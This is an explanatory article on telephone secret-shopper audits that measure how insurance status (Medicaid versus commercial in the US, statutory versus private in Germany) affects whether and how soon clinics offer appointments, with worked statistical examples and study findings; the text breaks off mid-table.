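# Secret-shopper and paired-profile audits of unequal treatment by insurance status, from receptionists to AI booking systems

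## Why insurance affects who gets an appointment, and how an audit tests for it

An insurance audit of medical appointments is a field experiment in which researchers pose as patients, ask clinics for a visit, and vary only who will pay. They mostly telephone and follow a script, and they call this a simulated-patient call, a secret-shopper study or a mystery-caller study. The callers record whether the clinic offers an appointment and how many days away it is, but they never attend. Most audits come from the United States and compare Medicaid with commercial insurance, while a smaller number from Germany compare statutory with private insurance. The method began with receptionists, but clinics now also take bookings through websites and AI software, which researchers can test with the same requests.

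### The payers and what they pay

Medicaid is the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The federal government and the states fund it jointly, and its members include children, pregnant women, older people and people with disabilities (*Tracking Changes in Primary Care Clinicians’ Medicaid Participation Using Novel Methods*). Together with the Children's Health Insurance Program, it covers almost 75 million people, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Managed Care as Medicaid’s Administrative Architecture* (2026). About 85% of members belong to some form of managed care, according to *Evaluating the Effects of Medicaid Payment Changes on Access to Physician Services* (2025) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Under managed care, the state pays a fee to a plan, which makes its own contracts with doctors, so the state does not pay them directly.

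Medicare, the federal insurance that almost everyone aged 65 and over has, pays doctors from a published fee schedule. People get commercial insurance through an employer or buy it themselves. Each commercial insurer negotiates its own fees and keeps a network, the set of doctors it has under contract.

Medicaid pays clinicians less than Medicare does, and commercial plans pay much more than either. KFF's *Medicaid-to-Medicare Fee Index* puts Medicaid fees in 2024 at 75% of Medicare's across all services and 66% for primary care, based on the services and weights in use in 2019. HealthDay's *Looking For A New Family Physician* (2026) reports a Health Affairs analysis that found 71% overall and 69% for office visits in the same year. *Physician and other health professional services* (2026), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that one large class of commercial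 plan paid clinicians 147% of Medicare's rates in 2024, up from 140% a year earlier. At these rates, when Medicare pays $100, a commercial plan of that class pays about $147 and Medicaid pays $71 to $75, about half the commercial fee.

That calculation is rough because the averages cover different sets of services. The ratio also varies widely by state, with Medicaid paying 52% of the Medicare rate in Rhode Island and 132% in Montana. The Medicaid figures cover only what states pay doctors directly, not what managed care plans pay, although MACPAC notes that plans have historically based their rates on the state's. Most doctors' Medicare rates fall by 2.31% in 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), so the ratio will probably change again soon.

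In Germany, nonprofit sickness funds provide statutory insurance to 88% of people, and private insurance covers 11%, mainly civil servants and people with high incomes, who may opt out of the statutory system (Commonwealth Fund's *Germany* gives both shares). Statutory contributions depend on income, at an average rate of 17.5% in 2026. Private premiums depend on health instead, as the German Council of Economic Experts (2026) explains. Insurance status matters for booking because doctors usually earn more from a privately insured patient. Andreas Gassen, who heads the national association of statutory-insurance doctors, warns that statutory patients may also have to wait for the next quarter once a practice has used up its budget, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Schneller zum Facharzt gegen Geld*. Gassen is a lobbyist involved in a dispute over pay cuts, so his warning calls for some caution.

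### The reasons practices give

Low fees alone can't explain why physicians turn Medicaid patients away. In a 2017 survey that MACPAC analysed, 96% of physicians said they accepted new privately insured patients, 88% new Medicare patients and 74% new Medicaid patients. Fees fall at least as much, in proportion, from commercial insurance to Medicare as from Medicare to Medicaid, yet acceptance falls by only 8 percentage points in the first case and by 14 in the second.

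Paperwork accounts for part of the remainder, because doctors are less likely to collect Medicaid's already smaller fee. NBER's *Administrative Burdens Lead Some Doctors to Avoid Medicaid Patients* (2021) summarises a study of 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015, in which economists added up the cost of resubmitting rejected claims and the money doctors lost by giving up on them. The total came to 17.4% of the value of a Medicaid claim, against 4.9% for Medicare and 2.8% for commercial insurance.

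Providers differ on what matters most in deciding whether to take Medicaid patients. Lehrbach, Last and colleagues (2026), in *Using Demand Analysis to Examine Private Practice Mental Health Providers’ Decision*, surveyed therapists who took no insurance for at least half of their clients. Asked about Medicaid, the therapists ranked low fees first, claims paperwork second and delayed payment third. *Factors Influencing Primary Care Providers’ Decisions to Accept New Medicaid Patients* (2019) surveyed 2,104 primary care providers in Michigan who already had Medicaid patients. Of these, 69% said their capacity to take any new patient was important to the decision, while 56% said the same of fees and 56% of the difficulty of finding specialists who would see Medicaid patients. In *Regional trends in perceptions of American Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons*, 62% of surgeons named fees as a barrier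 and 61% named patients' low engagement in their own care.

Limited capacity explains a gap between payers only where a practice keeps its last openings for patients who bring in more money, since a full practice has no room for anyone. Some practices do ration this way. In a 2023 Medscape survey of 251 doctors who accept Medicaid, 43% worked at practices that cap their number of Medicaid patients, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The biggest headaches for physicians working with Medicaid patients*. The doctors may not set the cap themselves. In Michigan, 43% of the providers said they had no influence on whether their practice took new Medicaid patients.

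### A booking, step by step

A patient's insurance can affect a booking at several points, few of which the patient sees. For example, in *Frontline perspectives on barriers to care for patients with California Medicaid*, Faiz, Blegen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 clinicians and administrators at a large academic medical centre in the Los Angeles area about how patients on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, get seen.

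A patient requests an appointment by phone or online, or a doctor sends a referral. In Germany, the practice's first question on the phone is often whether the caller has statutory or private insurance, and Spiekermann's *Gassens Spiel mit der Angst der Patienten* describes how answering "statutory" moves the caller down the queue. Receptionists still commonly make this decision, but AI phone agents, which answer the clinic's phone with a synthetic voice and can book visits, are starting to take over. Rock Health's newsletter *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?* lists recent launches by athenahealth and Amazon. It also reports that many Medicaid patients still rely on the phone and that voice systems struggle with accents. A clinic using these systems could therefore serve Medicaid patients worse even if it has no rule about insurance.

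**Insurance check.** Someone has to confirm that the patient's coverage is active, that the clinic has a contract with the plan, and that the plan will authorise the visit. Software can look up coverage, and staff handle the exceptions. At the Los Angeles centre, a call centre books the appointment before a financial clearance unit checks the insurance, so a patient can lose a booked appointment. One administrator said that at least once a week a patient learned only on arrival that their insurance had not cleared.

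**Visit type.** The scheduler classifies the request, such as a new-patient visit or a follow-up, and the type determines how long the slot is and which clinicians can take it. A clinic can direct Medicaid patients to a type with fewer slots or to different staff. The Michigan survey paper cites earlier work in which Medicaid appointments became easier to get as practices offered more of them with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A receptionist follows a protocol to choose the type, a website uses a fixed menu, and an AI phone agent infers the type from what the caller said.

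**Calendar search.** The scheduler or the software now looks for open slots, and fixed settings largely determine which ones it finds. If a doctor's calendar is open to Medicaid patients only on Tuesdays, a receptionist who says "nothing until March" is accurately reporting the available slots. An administrator in Los Angeles said some doctors took Medi-Cal only on certain days and others not at all. The staff Faiz and colleagues interviewed could not tell whether such limits came from the health system, the doctor or Medi-Cal. Patients can see the effect of these settings on German booking portals where, according to Deutschlandfunk, selecting statutory insurance often brings up a slot months away or none, while selecting self-payment usually brings up one within days.

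At the offer stage, several slots may be open, and the clinic chooses which to mention. Steering, which means moving a patient to a later slot, another site, a waitlist or self-payment because of their insurance, is easiest at this stage. A receptionist uses discretion, a portal follows its sort order, and an AI phone agent's offer depends on its instructions and how the model interprets them.

When a slot comes free, staff can call people on the waitlist in order of date, urgency or payer. Automated waitlists typically message several patients and give the slot to whoever answers first. That rule doesn't depend on insurance, but it favours people who can look at their phones at work.

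Reminders usually go out according to fixed settings, but the payer matters if coverage lapses between booking and visit. An administrator in Los Angeles described patients who had lost Medi-Cal coverage without knowing it and needed a new authorisation before anyone could see them.

**Overbooking.** Clinics sometimes book more patients into a slot than it can hold because they expect some not to come. A manager may do this by rule of thumb or use a no-show model, which predicts each patient's risk of missing the visit. If Medicaid coverage, or a trait associated with it, raises the predicted risk, Medicaid patients will share slots more often and wait longer at the clinic.

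A caller who hangs up after the offer gets no view of the waitlist, the reminders or the overbooking.

### What an audit measures

In an invented example, a woman calls a family practice on Tuesday and says she is 42, new in town, and needs someone to look at her blood pressure. She names a Medicaid plan, and the receptionist offers her a visit in five weeks. The following Tuesday, a second caller gives the same age, complaint and history but names a commercial plan, and the receptionist offers her a visit that Friday. Each invented patient's full set of details is called a profile, and a paired-profile test compares two requests whose profiles differ only in the trait being tested, here the insurance plan.

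One pair shows very little. Another patient may have cancelled in between, or a different receptionist may have picked up. The target of an audit is therefore an average over many clinics. Write Yᵢ(commercial) for what clinic *i* would do if the caller named commercial insurance, and Yᵢ(Medicaid) for what it would do at that same moment if she named Medicaid. For *n* clinics, the target is

D = (1/n) × Σ [ Yᵢ(commercial) − Yᵢ(Medicaid) ]

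If Y is 1 for an offer and 0 for none, D is the gap in the offer rate, the share of requests that end in an offer. If Y is the wait in days, D is the gap in waits. Nobody can observe both terms in a bracket at once, so auditors randomly assign the insurance or the order of the calls so that chance differences in timing average out across clinics.

*Accessibility to Obstetric Care in South Florida Based on Insurance* compared the answers of the same 71 obstetricians for three insurances. UnitedHealthcare was accepted by 69, Cigna by 70 and Medicaid by 32. D for UnitedHealthcare against Medicaid is therefore 37 out of 71, or 52 percentage points. The two commercial insurers differ by only one doctor, which is a useful check that the method does not itself create gaps. But the study began with 178 obstetricians and dropped 107, most of them because nobody could reach them, so the 52-point gap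 applies only to doctors whose offices could be reached.

D is the total effect of naming one payer instead of the other. It combines the effects of missing contracts, low fees, reluctance to deal with paperwork, and prejudice, without separating them.

Surveys and billing records cannot isolate the effect of insurance on getting an appointment, because patients with different insurance also differ in other ways. Medicaid patients differ from commercially insured ones in income, health and address. MedPAC's survey compares Medicare members aged 65 and over with privately insured people aged 50 to 64, so age differs along with insurance. Surveys also mostly reach people who already have a doctor. Heberlein, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, compares survey and audit findings. Low-income adults who were established on Medicaid or on private insurance reported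 similar access to primary care, but in an audit of new patients across ten states, almost 85% of privately insured callers got an appointment, compared with 58% of Medicaid callers. Billing records also miss refusals, because a refusal produces no bill. MACPAC cites a finding from 2016 claims that about one in three physicians saw either no Medicaid patients or fewer than one a month, but the claims cannot show how many Medicaid patients had asked those physicians for an appointment.

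The method is older than its use in medicine. In the decades after the Second World War, American civil rights groups sent Black and white testers to ask about the same flats, and in 1977 the US housing department ran paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Economists and sociologists then applied the idea to hiring, first with trained actors and later with paper applications, because two résumés can be matched more exactly than two actors. In the best-known résumé study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented applications to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A simulated-patient call falls between the actor and the résumé because the script is fixed but a person reads it aloud.

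### Four findings that are easy to confuse

"Medicaid patients can't get appointments" can mean at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

**The clinic does not take the plan.** Whether a clinic accepts a Medicaid patient can depend on the exact plan. Willamette Week's *A Bad Sign* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Providence Medical Group in Portland, Oregon, stopped new referrals to most of its specialty clinics for members of CareOregon, the area's largest Medicaid plan, while members of Providence's own smaller Medicaid plan kept their access. A caller there who says only "Medicaid" could correctly be told either yes or no.

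When a clinic accepts a caller's plan but offers no appointment, auditors can't tell from that call alone whether the calendar is full or the clinic is treating patients on that plan differently. They can only find out by placing a matching call as a commercially insured patient. In the ten-state audit, most privately insured callers who couldn't get an appointment were told that the office was taking no new patients, while Medicaid callers were more likely to be told that their insurance was the obstacle.

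**The clinic offers a later slot.** A wait can be measured only when a clinic offers an appointment, so clinics that refuse Medicaid drop out of the Medicaid average. If the busiest clinics refuse Medicaid, Medicaid waits can even look shorter. In the ten-state audit, waits were the same for both groups, at 5 to 8 days, even though offer rates differed by about 27 percentage points. *Access to Dermatological Appointments Based on Insurance Types in Hawaiʻi* found a similar pattern among 41 practices open to new patients. Of these, 34% accepted Medicaid and 95% accepted private insurance, and mean waits were 46.7 days for Medicaid and 37.9 days for private insurance. The difference in waits was not statistically significant, but only 14 practices accepted Medicaid, so the study could easily have missed a real delay.

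**The clinic treats the patient worse at the appointment.** This could mean a shorter visit, less preventive care or a longer wait. *Association of a Patient’s Type of Insurance With Preventive Service Delivery* starts from the hypothesis that Medicaid and uninsured patients get shorter visits and fewer preventive services than privately insured ones. Because audit callers never attend the appointment, researchers have to study this in real visits, where patients again differ in much more than their insurance.

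## How a simulated-patient call is designed and analysed

Before placing a simulated-patient call, researchers have to choose a list of clinics, a script, and a rule for handling each way the call can fail. Some of these choices can change the measured gap between payers by ten percentage points or more, so two audits with different rules can disagree even if the clinics behave the same.

### From a list of clinics to a coded result

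Clinic lists contain many errors. For the ten-state audit mentioned earlier, Rhodes, Kenney and colleagues (2014), in *Primary Care Access for new Patients on the eve of Health Care*, drew 12,108 offices from a commercial database and telephoned them before the audit began. They removed 2,690 that were duplicates, had closed, or didn't offer ordinary primary care to adults, and another 536 that nobody could reach after at least five attempts. In Arizona, Biviji, Vora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona*, started from state licensing records. Many optometrists had registered their home address, so three reviewers searched for each name online to find the practice.

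In *Assessing access to cardiologists and endocrinologists in the Texas ACA market*, Haeder, Lou and Xu (2026) deliberately kept directory errors in their sample. Their callers picked doctors from insurers' own online directories, as a patient would, and 22.8% of all calls to cardiologists ended in an appointment. Excluding the 37.3% of those calls that never reached anyone who could confirm the listing raises the share to about 36%. The lower figure measures how often a patient calling from the directory would get an appointment, while the higher one covers only calls that reached someone who could confirm the listing.

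The decision to exclude clinics that take no Medicaid matters even more. Rhodes and colleagues found that 3,140 of their 8,882 remaining offices (35.4%) accepted no Medicaid plan, and they placed no Medicaid calls to them. Their Medicaid offer rate of 57.9% therefore applies only to offices with a Medicaid contract. Counting the others as refusals would lower it to roughly 37% and widen the gap with commercial insurance from 27 points to about 47. In *Secret shopper studies* (2022), Rankin, Mosier-Mills and colleagues, whose group has published more than 20 such audits, advise against screening out these clinics because it biases the sample. That seems too strict. Excluding them makes sense when the audit is about how contracted clinics treat Medicaid callers, but an auditor who wants to know how many clinics are open to a Medicaid patient should call them all.

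The script gives the caller a reason for the visit and answers to likely questions. Rankin and colleagues recommend requesting an actual appointment rather than asking whether the clinic takes Medicaid in principle, because offices tend to overstate their capacity for hypothetical patients. In *Rural Ambulatory Access for Semi-Urgent Care* (Parks, Hoegh and Kuehl, 2015), the caller posed as a hiker on the Appalachian Trail, which explained why someone without a local address needed a doctor within two days. Callers usually ask for the earliest slot and often mention insurance only when the scheduler asks.

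Pilot calls help researchers remove unnecessary details from the script and find practical problems. The Arkansas Center for Health Improvement's *Arkansas Works Simulated ‘Secret Shopper’ Patient and Provider Practice Survey Report* (2018) initially gave some callers a family history of heart disease, but dropped this detail after 118 pilot calls because schedulers mostly wanted to know whether the patient was new. The pilot also found 15-minute holds, practices that wanted a Social Security number first, and a list in which nearly a quarter of the numbers did not belong to a primary care practice.

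Training keeps callers consistent, but a voice still reveals something about age, sex and background. Rhodes and colleagues hired ten callers by voice and balanced their characteristics across insurance types. In Arkansas, each of the six callers kept the same insurance throughout. The three callers with private plans used profiles aged 29 to 37, while the three on Medicaid used profiles aged 38 to 56, so voice and age both varied with insurance type.

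The Arkansas data allow a partial check on whether the callers' voices, rather than their insurance, caused the gap in appointments, because callers waited for the scheduler to raise insurance. At 157 practices, the scheduler asked both callers about insurance before deciding whether to offer an appointment, and privately insured callers got appointments far more often than Medicaid callers. At the other 190, where schedulers asked only one caller or neither, 48% of privately insured callers and 44% of Medicaid callers got an appointment. If the voices had caused the gap, it should have appeared in both groups of practices.

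The researchers then randomly assign the insurance the caller mentions to each clinic or, if each clinic gets two calls, which insurance is mentioned first. Mandell, Avila and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Gynecologic Emergency Triage and Appointment Wait Times*, called 557 American gynaecology offices twice each and also randomised the caller. Randomising the caller avoids the Arkansas problem because no caller's voice is tied to one type of insurance.

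Callers also need a rule for giving up. Mandell's callers hung up after five minutes on hold and tried again 24 hours later. Lima, Skerry and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Access to Spinal Surgery Based on Insurance Type*, allowed ten minutes and five attempts, but still had to exclude 65 of 120 Florida spine surgeons because callers could not reach their offices. A strict limit probably excludes the busiest clinics, because in Mandell's data each extra minute on hold was associated with a wait for an appointment about 5% longer. The limit should at least be the same for every payer.

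After the call, someone classifies the office's answer. Rhodes and colleagues counted it as an offer if the office gave a specific date and time, or promised to schedule the visit once it had further details, such as an insurance number. They counted it as a refusal if the office said it had no appointment available, and they recorded the reason. In Arkansas, two people coded the callers' notes separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

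If the clinic books a slot, the caller cancels it before hanging up or straight afterwards, so that the slot is available again to real patients and is back in the calendar before the second caller rings.

### Two calls to each clinic, or one

When an auditor calls each clinic twice, once under each type of insurance, differences between clinics, such as how full they are or how poor their district is, don't affect the measured gap in treatment. If each clinic instead gets one call under a randomly assigned insurance, these differences balance only on average, so the auditor needs more clinics. *To Match or Not to Match*, a chapter on audit design, treats the choice between these designs as substantive as well as statistical, because a second request can change the behaviour under study.

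In *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status* (2008), Lungen, Stollenwerk and colleagues telephoned 189 specialist practices around Cologne, posing as either a privately or a statutorily insured patient. They called each practice only once because they assumed that a second call with the same script would attract attention.

Some direct evidence of that danger comes from mortgage lending. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* describes an experiment in which 118 loan officers received four emails a week apart, two of them from same-sex couples. Across all four emails, same-sex couples were 11 percentage points less likely to get a reply. When the researchers kept only the first two emails, with at most one from a same-sex couple, the gap was 27 points. The officers had probably noticed something odd and changed how they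 answered. But keeping only the first email did not clearly change the gap further. Medicaid callers are also not rare at most clinics, so two calls probably carry much less risk than four emails did.

Auditors further lower the risk of detection by changing the patient's name and using a different caller. Rankin and colleagues advise waiting at least two weeks between calls, ringing on a different weekday, and having an excuse ready, such as that the caller is trying several offices in the area. Parks and colleagues also changed the medical complaint, so the calls in each pair differed in more than insurance. Random assignment keeps this difference from favouring either payer, but the difference adds noise.

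If the two calls to an office are far apart, its available appointments may change in between. Mandell and colleagues limited this by making all their calls within six business days, but that left receptionists little time to forget the first caller. They also mailed a debriefing letter after each call. If a letter arrived before the second call, the office would have learned that the study compared public with private insurance.

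A practice's software can recognise a caller's telephone number even when staff don't recognise the caller. In Arkansas, large health systems shared records between sites, so some practices told callers that their number was already "in the system". The analysts dropped these calls, 109 from privately insured callers and only 16 from Medicaid callers. Such an uneven loss can distort the comparison if practices in large systems treat Medicaid differently from independent ones. Rankin's group blocks its numbers, but several urgent care centres refused blocked calls. Central booking lines also make detection more likely, because one operator may hear the same story while answering for several clinics. Of the 557 offices in Mandell's study, 201 used such a line.

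The first caller can also take the slot that the second would have been offered. Suppose a clinic has one opening, which it always offers to a commercially insured caller but offers to a Medicaid caller only half the time. The true gap is 50 percentage points. If the commercial caller always calls first and keeps the slot, the Medicaid caller never gets it, and the measured gap is 100 points. If the Medicaid caller always calls first, each gets the slot half the time, and the measured gap is zero. If the order is randomised, the offer rate averages 75% for commercial callers and 25% for Medicaid callers. The measured gap is then correct, but both rates are 25 points too low. Cancelling the first booking promptly corrects the rates too, unless the clinic gives the slot to someone on its waitlist before the second call.

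### Working through 200 pairs

In an invented audit, 200 clinics each receive two calls in random order, one from a caller with commercial insurance and one from a caller with Medicaid. Sixty clinics offer a slot only to the commercial caller and 10 only to the Medicaid caller. The other 130 treat the callers alike. In the table, 90 of these are assumed to offer both callers a slot and 40 to offer neither.

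| | Medicaid caller gets an offer | Medicaid caller gets none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial caller gets an offer | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Commercial caller gets none | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The offer rates are 150/200 = 75% and 100/200 = 50%, so the gap is 25 points. The split pairs alone give the same figure, (60 − 10)/200. The 130 clinics that treated both callers alike cancel out in the subtraction, so the gap would be the same however many of them offered both callers an appointment rather than neither.

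The next step is to ask whether chance could produce such a lopsided split. If insurance made no difference, each of the 70 split clinics would be as likely to favour one caller as the other, like 70 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result lies from an even split. With *b* clinics favouring the commercial caller and *c* favouring the Medicaid caller, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 2,500 / 70 = 35.7

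If insurance had no effect, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about one audit in twenty and reach 35.7 in about two in a billion.

The test says nothing about how precisely the audit has measured the gap. For that, the analyst computes a standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n = √(70 − 12.5) / 200 = 0.038

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. That is 25 ± 7.4 points, or about 18 to 32.

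The audit is evidence of a net gap across the 200 clinics, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. Ten clinics favoured the Medicaid caller, probably because of chance differences in timing or staffing. Similar chance differences must explain some of the 60 results that favoured the other caller, so the audit doesn't show that 60 clinics discriminate.

Some papers report the ratio b/c instead, which is 6 here. This ratio is harder to interpret than the gap in percentage points, and it becomes unstable when *c* is small. Parks and colleagues compared callers who had insurance, or could pay at least $100 in advance, with callers who had neither, and got a ratio of 18 with a 95% interval from 5 to 154.

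If an analyst treats the 400 calls as unrelated, the result is the same 25-point difference but a wider interval, about 16 to 34. Calling 400 clinics once each would produce the same interval if the offer rates were the same. Matching the precision of the 200 pairs with single calls would require about 600 clinics. Pairing therefore requires a third fewer calls and two thirds fewer clinics, which matters most in a small state or a rare specialty.

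### How many clinics to call

The sample size for a paired audit depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, *g*, and the share of clinics expected to give the two callers different answers, *s*. A good approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × s / g²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. A 90% chance requires a constant of 10.5. Halving the gap quadruples the number of clinics needed. If 35% of clinics split, as in the example, an audit needs about 275 clinics to detect a gap of 10 points and 44 to detect a gap of 25 points.

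Few auditors know *s* in advance, and a pilot gives only a rough estimate. Parks and colleagues had to guess. They expected an offer rate of 60% for insured callers, wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and assumed a slightly negative correlation between a clinic's two answers. These figures imply that 64% of clinics would split, and they calculated that they needed 164 clinics. A positive correlation seems more likely, since a full clinic turns everyone away. If the correlation were equally strong but positive, about 100 clinics would have been enough, so their guess was cautious. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command does the exact calculation from the two shares of split clinics.

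The sample-size calculation gives the number of usable pairs, so the starting list must be longer. Parks and colleagues reached 190 of the 415 clinics they had identified, and in Mandell's audit 371 of 557 doctors met the inclusion criteria. If about half the clinics on the list will prove unusable, an audit that needs 275 pairs must start with about 550 clinics. Testing more traits also requires more calls. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives sample sizes for audits that vary several two-valued traits at once, such as insurance and language.

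### Waits exist only where there is an offer

Clinics that refuse Medicaid drop out of its average wait, so a comparison of averages can point the wrong way.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 clinics, 60 offer commercial callers a visit in 2 days, and the other 40, which are busier, offer one in 12 days. The 60 quicker clinics offer Medicaid callers a visit in 5 days, and the 40 busy ones refuse them. Every clinic treats Medicaid callers worse, but their average wait is 5 days, compared with 6 for commercial callers, because the average leaves out the refusals.

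| Measure | Commercial | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait among offers | 6 days | 5 days |
| Offered a visit within 3 days | 60% | 0% |
| Offered a visit within 7 days | 60% | 60% |
| Offered a visit within 14 days | 100% | 60% |
| Median wait, counting a refusal as longer than any wait | 2 days | 5 days |

The simplest remedy is a combined outcome such as "offered a visit within 14 days", which has a yes or no answer for every clinic, including those that refuse. The McNemar calculation then works as before. Parks and colleagues used this kind of outcome with a limit of 48 hours. The choice of limit can change the measured gap, which in the table is 60 points at 3 days, zero at 7 and 40 points at 14. Auditors should choose the limit before they see the data, preferably on medical grounds, and also report the results at other limits.

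A combined outcome counts the share of all callers who are offered an appointment within a set time. In the ten-state audit, about 75% of the callers who got an appointment could come in within two weeks, whether they said they had commercial insurance or Medicaid. Multiplying that share by each group's offer rate gives roughly 64% of all commercial callers and 43% of all Medicaid callers, a gap of about 20 points.

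The same caution applies to the Arizona audit. Biviji and colleagues found an average wait of 13 days for both payers, but up to 74% of practices did not serve children on Medicaid. In Germany, Lungen and colleagues excluded 13 practices that saw only private patients. A statutory patient would never get an appointment at one of these, so the difference in waits they measured covers only practices open to both groups.

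A paired audit can also compare waits only at the clinics that offered both callers a slot. In the invented example this gives 5 days against 2, which is a fair comparison for those 60 clinics but leaves out the other 40. There may also be very few such clinics. Of the 157 Arkansas practices that asked both callers about insurance, only about 19 offered both an appointment, and similar average waits at so few practices cannot rule out a delay of several days.

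With single calls, the auditor doesn't know which clinics would have offered visits to both kinds of caller, but can still calculate bounds for those clinics, the smallest and largest differences in wait consistent with the data. The calculation assumes that any clinic willing to see a Medicaid caller would also see a commercial one. In the example, 60% of clinics offer Medicaid callers a visit and all offer commercial callers one, so 60% of the commercial waits must come from clinics open to both. If those are the shortest 60%, they average 2 days and Medicaid callers wait 3 days longer. If they are the longest 60%, they average 8.7 days and Medicaid callers wait 3.7 days less. The auditor therefore can't tell which group waits longer, an uncertainty that would be missed by simply comparing average waits.

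The statistical model also has to suit the distribution of waits, many of which are short while a few last several months. Lungen and colleagues used a model that estimates a ratio of waits and allows for this extra spread. Mandell and colleagues used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean once the model has accounted for differences between doctors. They found no significant effect of insurance overall, but a significant effect in each of four medical scenarios, with Medicaid callers waiting longer in one and less in the other three. These results are more likely to reflect understated random variation than four real effects.

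### When the clinic asks for a member number

A scheduler may ask for an insurance card number, which an invented patient does not have. The National Health Law Program, an American legal advocacy group, lists providers' refusal to schedule without proof of identity among the limits of secret-shopper surveys. In 11.7% of calls, Rhodes and colleagues couldn't tell whether an appointment was available, often because the office's scheduling software required an insurance number before it would show any slots.

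A good script lets callers complete some of these calls. The Arkansas callers said they didn't have the card with them and asked whether they could bring it to the visit. Parks's caller promised to call back with the details, then cancelled the appointment before the call ended. No clinic refused to finish the booking because the numbers were missing.

The auditor can exclude calls that remain unresolved or count them as refusals. Rhodes and colleagues excluded them. Their paper gives the number of calls assigned and analysed for each payer, so readers can recalculate the result under other rules. The figures below are approximate because they apply the paper's weighted offer rates to unweighted numbers of calls.

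| Treatment of unresolved calls | Commercial | Medicaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, as published | 84.7% | 57.9% | 27 points |
| Counted as refusals for both payers | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Refusals for commercial, offers for Medicaid | 75% | 63% | 11 points |
| Offers for commercial, refusals for Medicaid | 86% | 50% | 36 points |

When about the same share of calls goes unresolved for both payers, counting those calls as refusals lowers both offer rates and shrinks the gap slightly. Rhodes and colleagues argue that the similar shares make a substantial bias unlikely. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the unresolved calls could still have had different outcomes for each payer. The last two rows show the most extreme possibilities. Neither is plausible, but a gap remains even in the one that reduces it most.

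The Arkansas study instead counted these calls as no appointment. Among its 347 pairs, requests for an insurance or Social Security number ended 14 private and 12 Medicaid calls. Dropping them would widen the gap between private and Medicaid callers only from 27 to 28 percentage points. Screening or paperwork requirements ended another 57 private and 35 Medicaid calls, and dropping those as well would widen the gap to 37 points.

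That larger figure is probably too high. Many practices refused Medicaid callers' insurance before reaching the paperwork. Callers who reached it had often passed the main obstacle, and their chance of an appointment was probably better than the average for Medicaid callers, whereas dropping them assumes it was only average.

Counting the calls as refusals may also mislead, because a real member could read the number off the card and might not have been refused. It is safest to record these calls separately and publish the gap under both rules. Where such calls are common, neither rule measures the gap precisely. In Oregon, which was reorganising its Medicaid plans at the time, Rhodes and colleagues could not determine the outcome of almost 20% of calls.

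## What telephone audits of human schedulers have found

In American telephone audits going back more than twenty years, schedulers have offered Medicaid callers fewer appointments than privately insured callers, and the gap is widest for specialists. In Germany, where nearly all practices treat statutory patients, most callers get an offer whatever their insurance, and the main difference is how long they wait.

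### Offers in the United States

For *Insurance Status and Access to Urgent Ambulatory Care Follow-up Appointments* (2005), Asplin, Rhodes and colleagues had eight research assistants telephone 499 randomly chosen clinics in nine US cities. According to California Healthline's *Insurance Status Determines Access to Follow-Up Care, Study Finds*, the callers said they had been in an emergency department the night before with pneumonia, high blood pressure or a suspected tubal pregnancy, and needed a follow-up visit as early as possible. Callers who claimed private insurance got an appointment within a week 64% of the time, compared with 34% for those who claimed Medicaid. Almost three quarters of the clinics never tried to find out how serious the problem was, so medical urgency can't have had much influence on who got an appointment.

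Asplin's team also tested callers with no insurance, which gives some evidence about motive. According to the US government's summary of the study, *Insurance status influences patients' access to urgent followup appointments*, uninsured callers who offered to pay the whole fee in cash got an appointment 63% of the time, about as often as privately insured callers (66%). Those who offered $20 and asked to arrange payment of the rest later got one only 25% of the time. Clinics evidently cared how sure they were of being paid. A general dislike of patients without private insurance would not produce this pattern, although a caller who can pay in full also sounds better off than one who can't. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a low fee from that of the risk of an unpaid bill, and Medicaid exposes doctors to both.

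The gap was wider in specialist care for children. For *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance* (2011), Bisgaier and Rhodes had callers pose as mothers when telephoning clinics in eight specialties in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Each clinic got two calls, one about a child with public insurance and one about a child with private insurance. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, the clinics refused 179 children on Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program (66%), compared with 29 privately insured children (11%).

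A shortage of appointments explains little of this. Penn Medicine reports that the study covered 273 clinics and that the children's symptoms were identical. Since only 29 clinics refused the privately insured child, at least 150 of the 179 that turned away the publicly insured child had room for the privately insured one. The clinics that offered both children a visit, at most 94 of the 273, made the publicly insured child wait 42 days on average, compared with 20 for the privately insured child. These were the clinics most willing to take public insurance.

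The reason for the refusals is less clear. A Washington Monthly commentary on the study noted that Illinois paid Medicaid fees below market rates and had a reputation for late payment and burdensome paperwork. It also suggested that some doctors worry about how their more profitable patients react to people on Medicaid. Each of these would lead to the same refusals, so the calls can't show which ones were responsible.

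The table adds the ten-state primary care audit by Rhodes and colleagues, which placed Medicaid calls only to offices with a Medicaid contract.

| Audit | Visit requested | Private offer rate | Medicaid offer rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asplin and colleagues | Urgent follow-up within a week | 64% | 34% | 30 points | 1.9 |
| Bisgaier and Rhodes | Specialist for a child | 89% | 34% | 55 points | 2.6 |
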